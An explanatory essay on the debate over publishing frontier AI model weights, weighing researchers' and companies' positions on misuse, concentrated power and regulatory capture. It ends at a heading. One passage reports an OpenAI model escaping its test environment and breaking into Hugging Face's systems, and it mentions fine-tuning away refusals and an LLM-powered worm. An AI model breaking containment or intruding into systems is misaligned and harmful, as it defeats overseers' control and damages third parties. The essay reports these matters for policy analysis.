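# Open versus closed frontier AI: the dispute over safety, regulation and who benefits from restrictions

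## What are open and closed models, and what is in dispute?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Governments have to decide whether to restrict publishing weights, and people on every side tend to treat two questions as one: whether published weights endanger the public, and whether the companies that warn of the danger would profit from the restrictions.

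The dispute matters more because some open models now count as frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, and open models held the next four. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also cites an average lag of about four months. The size of the gap depends a good deal on who measures it. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and its own tests put the model within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on real users' sessions, the same model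 came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### What a downloader gets

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text, comparing its predictions with what actually comes next, and slightly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions. The weights are the product of this training, and the software that runs them is short by comparison and largely standard. Someone who has the weights therefore has the model itself, while the customer of a closed model sends requests to a copy that someone else runs.

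Running Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* takes essentially two commands, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. One installs a serving program and the other starts the model. The main obstacle is the model's size. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they still fill 1.4 terabytes, which, as IT之家 noted, is too much for practically any single consumer graphics card. A large company or a government can run the model, but most individuals would have to rent machines or pick a smaller one.

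A hospital with its own copy of an open model can process patient records without sending them to anyone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list this control over sensitive data as a benefit of open weights. Nobody else can switch off the hospital's copy, whereas customers of closed models can lose access. In 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline.

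Someone who downloads the weights can also record the calculations that lead to an answer and test which of them matter, while a customer sees only the answer. This makes it easier for outside researchers to find flaws, but it also helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a weakness found in an open model may also exist in similar closed ones.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model. It costs far less than training from scratch because it starts from weights that are already trained. A law firm might fine-tune a general model for legal drafting, but the same procedure can also remove refusals that a model was trained to give.

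Finally, the downloader can share copies, altered or not, within the developer's terms. This makes publication irreversible. Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. A closed developer who discovers a flaw can fix it for every customer at once, whereas the publisher of an open model can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

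The abilities that make an open release useful also make it dangerous. A hospital can run the model unobserved, but so can a fraudster, and developers have no way to limit this to the hospital.

### From closed access to open source

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, starting with models that no outsider can use. Four levels are enough to follow the dispute.

| Level of access | What an outsider gets | Example, November 2026 |
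|---|---|---|
| Closed, for vetted customers | Answers through an API, after the developer has approved the customer | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Closed, on general sale | Answers through an app or API | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | The weights, on the developer's own terms | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Open source | Weights, training code and training data, under a free licence | Olmo 3 (Ai2, a US non-profit institute) |

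The two closed examples come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements. The levels describe releases, and a company can move a model from one level to another. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so the model was closed for twelve days. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning as a service on their own machines, where they can see what the customer is doing and stop it.

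The models in the last row are also much smaller. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* lists the larger Olmo 3 at 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly ninety times as many. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the full account of training data that the leading definition of open source AI requires. The dispute over frontier models is therefore almost entirely about open weights, even when the people involved say "open source".

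AI models are often called open source, but the label is contested. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has written one for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. When the definition appeared, Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* pointed out that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had championed "open source AI" while his company disclosed nothing about the data behind its Llama models. According to The Decoder, the Initiative had repeatedly criticised Meta over this.

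When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, EleutherAI's Pythia and an earlier version of Olmo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably fail too, on its licence alone, because some companies have to ask permission. Metro Libre reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell the model to others as a service.

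Other critics think the Open Source Initiative's definition is too loose because it lets developers withhold training data that they cannot legally share. Without all the data, they argue, nobody can fully reproduce or check a system. The Initiative replies that privacy and copyright law often let developers train on data, such as medical records, that they cannot pass on, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI would require developers to release the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and says it does not make a model open.

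Releasing the training data has mostly scientific value. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a case in which researchers used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) to show that paraphrased benchmark questions in the training text can inflate apparent progress, which they could not have done with the weights alone. Ai2 makes Olmo and is arguing for its own approach, but the example is still sound. The safety worry is mainly about the weights, because a person who wants to remove a model's refusals needs little else. A release at the third level in the table therefore carries most of the risk of full openness with only part of the scientific benefit.

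The label could also have legal weight. Bengio and colleagues note that people still disagree over whether open-weight models should face special requirements or receive exemptions. If legislators exempt "open source" models from some duty and leave the term vague, a good deal of money will depend on whether Llama or Kimi qualifies. The Initiative's definition would not help legislators tell safe models from dangerous ones, because the Initiative deliberately left safety out of it.

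### The other terms of the argument

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and user monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, but TecAdmin reports that Mythos, the version for vetted customers, has fewer of the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's machines, so a downloaded model includes only the safeguards built into its weights. Moonshot tried to build in such a safeguard by removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It reports a modest reduction in capability, with the published version solving 81 per cent of the problems on an internal cybersecurity test, against 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

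Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A start-up might ask a closed model a million questions, then train a small model to imitate the answers. Rivals can therefore copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights.

Licensing, in this debate, means requiring a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. For example, an agency might have to approve a training run before it begins. The "licence" attached to a downloaded model, by contrast, sets out the developer's terms for the user. Release limits are rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on publishing a model's weights. A government might, for instance, order a developer to wait six months between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. A threshold is the level of computing power, cost, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. For example,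 a testing duty might apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm that a model causes or enables. A bank that lost money to criminals who used a fine-tuned open model might sue the company that published the original weights. It is far from settled whether the bank should win. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

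An incumbent is an established firm that new competitors would have to displace. OpenAI, for example, is an incumbent to a start-up with a new chatbot. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. It would occur if an agency required every developer to use one large laboratory's in-house procedure as a safety test, and only that laboratory could run it cheaply.

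### Two questions in one dispute

Anyone judging a proposed restriction has to ask whether it would reduce harm and who would gain from it commercially. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. The four rules in this table are invented, but none is unusual.

| | Incumbents gain | Incumbents do not gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls** | An expensive test before release that does catch models able to help build a pathogen, and that only the richest developers can afford | A duty on the largest closed laboratories to guard their weights against theft |
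| **Harm does not fall** | A registration fee of several million dollars for every release, with no test attached | A "lawful use only" notice on every download page |

A laboratory may lobby for an expensive test for dangerous models because the cost will drive its smaller rivals out of business, and a journalist may be able to prove this from the laboratory's emails. The test still catches the dangerous models. The emails are evidence of who gains from the rule, but anyone arguing that the rule is useless has to examine what the test detects.

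It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat proof of danger as proof that a particular rule is good policy. If researchers proved that an open model helps novices make a pathogen, that would be a reason to do something. It would not show that a given rule, such as the registration fee, would have stopped the model, spread its costs fairly, or worked better than a cheaper rule.

The theft rule is included because it contradicts the usual view that safety rules burden open developers and spare closed ones. The market leaders would have to pay for better security. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, and Bengio and colleagues observe that closed models are on average more capable, which makes them attractive to thieves. As of December 2025, the researchers knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

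A speaker's commercial interest matters somewhat to the first question because it affects how far others can trust claims made without evidence. When a closed laboratory warns of dangers based on internal tests that nobody else has seen, its interest is a good reason to ask for the tests. Once independent researchers have repeated them, the interest no longer matters. The same standard applies to companies that oppose restrictions, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which joined more than twenty others in a July 2026 letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

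Real rules will not fit neatly into one cell, because a rule can reduce harm a little and protect incumbents a lot, and somebody then has to weigh one against the other. Measuring the reduction in harm requires a baseline, so researchers speak of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. The two questions are also partly linked. Landay argues in the Stanford HAI article that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them concentrates those blind spots. If he is right, a rule that drives out open competitors creates some danger, and any estimate of how much the rule protects the public must subtract that danger.

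## Where do leading researchers stand, and why?

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. By late 2023 they were arguing on social media with each other and with Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, about whether AI might lead to catastrophe. VentureBeat described Hinton and Bengio as deeply worried. Ng and LeCun thought the worry was overblown, or even a story that big technology firms told to consolidate their power. A year later Hinton and Bengio supported a California AI safety bill that Ng and LeCun opposed.

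This split only partly predicts where researchers stand on open weights. A researcher who is sure that AI will never escape human control may still not want to give fraudsters a free hacking tool. Another may not want three companies to own superhuman AI precisely because they fear it. This section therefore explains how each researcher's view of AI leads to their view on publishing weights.

### Yann LeCun

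LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models. That autumn he addressed a long post to Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* summarises the post, and Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quotes parts of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

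1. AI systems will come to hold all of human knowledge and culture.
2. If governments regulate open AI development, a handful of American and Chinese companies will control those systems.
3. Such control would endanger democracy and cultural diversity.
4. The catastrophes that others fear are far-fetched, because people design AI systems and can build in objectives and guardrails that keep them safe.
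5. Governments should therefore leave open research and development alone and regulate products.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell come into it because LeCun thinks their "fear-mongering" gives ammunition to corporate lobbyists. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". (The Decoder has OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever in Amodei's place.)

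The first three steps make a serious case. People already ask chatbots about medicine, history and politics, and whoever decides how a popular chatbot answers has a lot of influence. An open model lets a publisher in Senegal or a university in Finland change the answers. But step 2 holds only if the rules are strict enough to stop open development. If a rule delayed the few most capable models by some months, the publisher and the university would still have plenty of open models to modify.

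Step 4 is weaker. LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. That argument is about whether an AI system would want to dominate people, and it doesn't address what the person who downloads the system wants. A model that obeys every instruction is useful to a criminal, and guardrails don't help much if the criminal can fine-tune them away. To reach his conclusion, LeCun also needs the models to be too weak to help criminals much. He does believe something like this. In 2023 he thought the fuss over large language models was overblown, and he has argued that AI is still far from human-level intelligence. But this claim applies to particular models at a particular date, so someone has to check it again for each new generation.

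LeCun also argued that calling for regulation of AI research implies that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. But aviation authorities regulate the work of aircraft engineers without thinking this of them. Regulation can be warranted because competent people make mistakes and competitors pressure each other to rush.

His job at Meta gave him an obvious interest, though The Decoder argued at the time that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, and that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own AI company and has kept the same view. On 22 November 2026, according to NDTV, he wrote that ever since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing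 press for Arabic to keep control of dogma. NDTV points out, however, that printers in Aleppo were producing Arabic books in 1706, and that historians doubt some accounts of the bans.

Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Even if LeCun is right about the motive, that only means someone independent should check Amodei's warnings. The 2023 post remains the better statement of LeCun's case, because readers can assess its reasons for openness without knowing anything about Amodei's character.

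### Andrew Ng

Ng co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems. Cheap, plentiful models help that business. In 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, so his interests are mixed.

In August 2026, Ng shared a stage with Hinton and Fei-Fei Li at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Ng blamed prominent AI labs for much of the fearmongering. He said the same companies that had warned of extinction and mass unemployment were now lobbying for "laws that crack down on open-weight models". Ng accepts that AI brings cybersecurity risks, but he rejects the idea that it is becoming a separate species that could take over the world. He thinks a model may become good at everything from school exams to cyberattacks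 simply because it was trained on the public internet.

At Davos in 2025 he had described AI as a tool for empowering people, to be developed responsibly within existing regulatory frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?*. His overall argument is that existing law can deal with people who misuse a tool, so a special law against open weights would add little safety. Because such a law would also remove the free alternative to the closed labs, he thinks governments should refuse to pass it.

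The fear behind this is that a few AI labs could become gatekeepers, as Apple and Google are for mobile apps. Those two companies set the terms on which most app developers reach their customers, and can change them. If a few labs owned every capable model, a start-up that built a tutoring service on one of them would be in the same position. With an open model, it could reject a provider's terms and run the model elsewhere.

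But Ng's account of how models learn creates a problem for his position. If a model picks up cyberattack skills from general training, a developer who only wants to release a useful model may also release a hacking tool. Moonshot's experience suggests that this is hard to avoid, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its cybersecurity skill even when trained without cybersecurity data. Existing law is also harder to enforce when nobody can see the misuse. Fraud is illegal whichever model the fraudster uses, but police may find it easier to investigate if a company has kept a record of the fraudster's requests.

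### Fei-Fei Li

Li is a Stanford professor, a former chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, and the head of the start-up World Labs, according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*. She created ImageNet, the database of labelled pictures that researchers used to train many of the image-recognition systems of the 2010s.

Li worries about who gets to do research. In a commentary for Fortune in August 2024, she argued that California's AI safety bill would harm universities and the public sector. Few universities can afford to train a large model, so students and academics depend on the ones that companies publish. If the law makes companies reluctant to publish models, academics will lose access first, while the companies' own researchers carry on. Li concludes that rules for AI should protect open development.

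A closed lab could answer that it will give academics special access. That would help a student who needs a capable model for a project, but it would help a critic of the lab less, because the critic would need the lab's permission to look for its mistakes.

Li still supports some regulation. In 2025 she helped lead a report to California's governor in favour of transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. At Ai4 she called the choice between open and closed an artificial binary, pointing out that physicists publish most of nuclear science while governments tightly control uranium and other fissile material. The comparison is good, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a model's weights are more like the physics or the uranium.

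### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton has compared model weights to fissile material, and his reasoning is mostly about money. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports that at an earlier Ai4 conference he called publishing the weights of large language models "crazy". Training such a model can cost more than $100 million, which most criminal gangs can't come close to affording, but fine-tuning an existing one is much cheaper. Publishing the weights spares the gangs the cost of training, which would otherwise keep them out, and Hinton expects "terrible cyber attacks" to follow.

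In Toronto in February 2024, Hinton said regulators should concentrate on closing off large language models. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) quotes him comparing open release to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops.

The comparison with enriched uranium makes Hinton's case look stronger than it is. A small business has no use for uranium but may have many for a language model, and a security team can use the same model to find flaws before criminal gangs do. Publishing a model also removes only one obstacle to misuse, and how much that matters depends on the other obstacles. A gang might already be able to use a smaller model, trick a closed one into helping, or hire a programmer.

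Hinton, now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, left Google in May 2023, partly so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. His estimate of the danger has not come down since. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20 per cent and said that LeCun was too optimistic, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He likened current AI to a tiger cub, which is harmless only while it is small.

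At Ai4 in August 2026, he brought up recent University of Toronto work on a new kind of computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm looks for the same flaw everywhere, but this one uses language models to find new flaws as it goes, at minimal cost. The example matters for open weights because nobody can cut off a worm that runs its own copy of an open model, as a developer could if the worm depended on a closed one.

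Hinton has for years distinguished between what he thinks is dangerous and what he thinks can still be prevented. In the same speech in Toronto, he said that slowing AI down was no longer feasible because too much money was pushing it forward, and that this was why he had not signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but he did not think this made AI any safer. He could similarly give up on keeping weights private, for instance because Chinese companies keep publishing them, and still think publishing them is just as dangerous.

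### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Fortune (2023) described him as the only one of the three prizewinners who had not taken a job with a large technology company.

Bengio's position is harder to place than Hinton's because he shares much of LeCun's worry about concentrated power. In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos, that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It shared the model with a small group of American technology firms so that they could repair their systems first. Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). Other companies and countries didn't get access, and the Bank of England had to press Anthropic to give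 it to British banks.

Bengio doesn't want Mythos published. He thinks powerful open models could be more dangerous than Mythos, because anyone can strip out their safeguards and use them to attack software. He has long supported open source and still credits it with making systems more transparent and democratic, but he argues that these benefits outweigh the danger only up to some level of capability. Because the choice of that level affects everyone, he thinks a company shouldn't make it alone. He would give the decision to an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them, and he wants an international agreement that includes China.

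Bengio put the leading Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and said that this did little to reduce the risk. If he is right, keeping a model like Mythos closed gives defenders about half a year to repair software before something similar is available to download. Only organisations with access to the closed model can make use of that time, which links his complaint about the excluded banks to his fear of open models.

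The weak point in Bengio's comparison with drug regulation is that it doesn't settle which uses of a general model an agency should test, or how bad a result should be before the agency refuses approval. A drug regulator tests a medicine for a particular illness, whereas people use a general model for thousands of things. An agency that sets the threshold for refusal too low would produce the concentration of power that Bengio objects to.

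### Stuart Russell and the letter of October 2026

Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook and founded a research centre at Berkeley that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He and Bengio testified at the same US Senate hearing in July 2023. Russell points out that makers of aircraft and medicines have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. He argues that AI developers can't do this yet because they don't understand their systems well enough. He therefore wants governments to ban certain behaviour, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and to take any system that breaks these rules off the market.

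In practice, this standard would be harder on open models, though it doesn't single them out. A government can order a company to stop selling a model but can't retrieve the copies that people have downloaded, so an open developer would have to prove more in advance. One objection is that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Russell answered in the hearing that difficulty is no excuse, which will probably satisfy only people who already share his view of the stakes.

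Closed labs have since had trouble with the behaviour on Russell's list. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and similar disclosures followed. On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter in response. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that they want an international body to standardise containment, meaning the measures that keep an AI system inside its test environment. Developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

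The letter counts against the view that worried scientists lobby for the closed labs, because its demands would fall heavily on those labs, which would have to disclose their own failures to competitors and customers. It also has little bearing on open weights, because a model that anyone can download is no longer contained. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has separately floated an idea more relevant to the dispute, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the release of models as well as their testing.

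### Researchers between the camps

Several researchers have focused less on catastrophe than on the effects of particular releases. They disagree on some points, but all are reluctant to judge openness in general.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to LeCun on policy without relying on his confidence that the danger is far-fetched. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare limiting who has powerful AI with a strategy they call resilience, which assumes that bad actors will get it and strengthens whatever they might attack. They expect limits on access to fail as the cost of building a given capability falls, and to concentrate power in the meantime. Better software security, an example of resilience, works against attackers whichever model they use.

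This is persuasive where defenders can move fast. A company can repair a flaw in its software within days. But a vaccine against a new pathogen may take months to develop and longer to distribute, so even a short delay in the spread of a dangerous model could matter a lot.

Percy Liang directs a centre at Stanford that studies large AI models, and co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power for running open ones. He has argued for openness mainly on scientific grounds. Outsiders can't check a claim about a model if they don't know how its developer trained it, so he wants developers to disclose much more, whether or not they publish the weights. His centre has graded companies on their transparency, and he has also started Marin, a project that trains models in public and shares even its failed experiments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper he wrote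 with Narayanan, Kapoor and others, argued that critics of open release should show its marginal risk.

Elizabeth Seger started from a similar position but reached a more cautious conclusion. In 2023, she led a paper called *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. She and her co-authors accepted that open release had served software well, but argued that some future models would probably be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways. For example, a lab might give outside researchers deep access to a model, or release it in stages and monitor the effects. This would preserve much of the scientific value of openness, but it would do little for LeCun's publisher in Senegal, who would still need someone else's permission.

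Nathan Lambert argues that if American developers stop publishing open models, people will keep downloading them from China. He was working on the Olmo models at Ai2 in August 2025 when he launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for more American open models. Researchers and companies everywhere, he said, build on the best open model they can find, and that model was increasingly Chinese. He wants the United States to fund its own open models. Ai2 made such models, so it would have benefited from this policy. Anyone can still check his claim about who publishes the leading ones, though it doesn't show that any of them is safe.

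### Disagreements of fact, value and trust

Some of these disputes are factual, and evidence could settle them. LeCun and Hinton disagree about how capable language models are and how soon they might become dangerous. Hinton and the Princeton researchers put different weight on what attackers gain and what defenders can do about it. Bengio worries that AI can now search publicly available code for flaws much faster than people can, which would turn one of open-source software's old strengths into a weakness. But maintainers can run the same search, and it should be possible to measure whether they or attackers benefit more. Ng and Hinton are closer on cybersecurity than their reputations suggest, since both accept that AI makes cyberattacks a more serious problem.

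Researchers would still disagree about open models if they agreed on the facts, because they also differ in their values. At a panel in Davos, Bengio and the AI researchers Yejin Choi and Eric Xing agreed on many of current AI's limitations, but the panel still split over open-source development, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*. If everyone accepted that publishing a certain model would lead to fifty more serious cyberattacks a year but would also stop two companies from dominating the market, LeCun would probably still publish it and Hinton would not, because they disagree about whether concentrated power is worse than misuse.

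The two harms also differ in how reversible they are. A government can break up a company but can't recall released weights, which favours caution about releasing them. LeCun could reply that a company which controls what people read and learn may become too powerful for any government to break up.

The remaining disagreement is about whether governments would rein in the companies, which almost nobody in this dispute trusts. Ng thinks the labs are using fear to get the laws they want. Hinton thinks industries routinely resist regulation, as tobacco firms did, and he doesn't want to leave the rules to "people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg". Both could be right, because a company can welcome rules that bind its rivals and fight rules that bind itself. Hinton compares regulation to a steering wheel, and Bengio wants an agency to take decisions away from the companies. Ng and LeCun expect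 the largest companies to end up controlling the regulation.

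## What have the companies asked for, and who would gain?

Ng and LeCun both suspect the closed labs of spreading fear to get laws that suit them. If they are right, a company's warnings should increase as its sales grow and it has more to protect. The records of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic fit this pattern in some years and contradict it in others.

### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several passable paragraphs at a time, but published only the smallest version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news and to impersonate others. It then published larger versions one by one while watching for abuse. By November, when it released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

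LeCun says Amodei's campaign against open models began with GPT-2, which Amodei worked on at OpenAI. But OpenAI had no product at the time that a free model could undercut, and it asked governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI overestimated the danger. That is a reason to want evidence for later warnings from the same people, though the delay did little harm to openness, since OpenAI released the full model within nine months.

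In May 2023, when OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions and access to GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. The Information reported that year that OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of proprietary models wanted governments to regulate the most capable models, and that such rules could seriously hinder Meta and the start-ups that relied on open models.

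Altman answered by pointing to the threshold, below which OpenAI said the agency should leave start-ups and open-source projects alone. This exemption was generous in 2023, when open models were far behind, but it would help Moonshot much less now that its models are near the frontier. Someone worried about dangerous models could be expected to propose a threshold that spares open models only while they are weak, but so could someone worried about competitors.

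Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He gave up on licences just as rivals were catching up, which is odd if he had wanted them mainly to keep rivals out. But he may have changed his position because the new administration disliked AI regulation, or because a licensing agency can delay the market leader as well as everyone else.

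In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it fell short of the company's threshold for "High" risk. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept its weights private. Publishing a smaller model while selling a better one costs a closed lab little business, so gpt-oss doesn't show much more than that OpenAI has no objection to open weights as such.

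By July 2026, OpenAI was sending mixed messages about open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", but asked for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI hadn't explained how open models would fit into that framework.

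Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had hired to build a team on frontier AI policy, argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball accepts that open models spread existing AI about as fast as closed ones do. But he thinks they slow the development of better AI, because investors won't put billions into a training run if a free competitor soon matches the result. His argument was awkward for OpenAI, which signed a letter in favour of open weights within days. It was also a little awkward for Ball. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called open models a strategic advantage for the United States.

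Ball treats closed labs' revenue as a public good because it pays for progress. *Open-source communism*, a post in the newsletter continuouswritting, objects that he is applying ordinary economic intuitions to a field that has historically behaved differently. So far investors don't seem discouraged. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, after more than a year of strong Chinese open models, though that was before Kimi K3, the July model that alarmed Silicon Valley. If Ball is right that open models slow progress by reducing closed labs' revenue, anyone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast has a new reason to favor open weights.

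### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its position more visibly than either closed lab. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the first Llama models, released in February 2023, gave Meta influence over what other developers built, while its rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

When Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open source AI alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he said that giving models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue because Meta didn't sell access to them. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* reports that he also didn't want to depend on another company's AI, after Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. He told governments that keeping American models closed wouldn't stop China from getting them, because spies could steal the weights,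 and would only disadvantage America's allies and smaller American companies.

A year later, however, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this to mean that the company might publish less. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private. By then, according to Jewish World Review's *Zuckerberg AI*, Meta wanted models it could charge for, so the commercial reason Zuckerberg had given for openness in 2024 mostly no longer applied.

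People who call Anthropic's safety concerns a pretext should probably say the same of Meta's in 2025. Zuckerberg may have been sincere, but there is at least as much reason to suspect Meta's motives as Anthropic's, because he had a new and expensive laboratory, a plan to sell its models, and a safety argument for not giving them away.

On 10 August 2026 Meta changed direction again. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, and said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after several of its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argues that AI is safest when many people have it, because they can check one another. He writes that if only one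 person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would become fairer.

The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides and a judge. It works less well for an attack the victim doesn't expect, and Zuckerberg partly accepts this. On cybersecurity, he wants labs to help the government repair critical systems early. On biology, he says Meta would adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to emerge. Although that would be a cautious approach to an ordinary new product, it is risky when the harm could be a pandemic.

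He asked the government for four things that bear on this dispute:

- It should not restrict foreign open models.
- It should loosen the rules on distillation and training data for American developers.
- It should keep export controls on chips, which slow down foreign labs.
- It should not delay releases, even by a month. Labs would instead give the government early copies of a model during training, along with engineers to help use them.

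All four requests would help a company in Meta's position. Looser rules on distillation help a developer that is behind learn from the leaders' models. Chip controls slow Moonshot and DeepSeek, Meta's main rivals in open models. The first request, free access to those rivals' models, is the least self-serving because it also exposes Meta to competition.

Zuckerberg also offered to limit his own power by having Meta's board approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them. But Meta is, as he acknowledges, founder-controlled, and a founder who controls the votes can usually replace directors who oppose him.

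### Amodei's testimony in 2023

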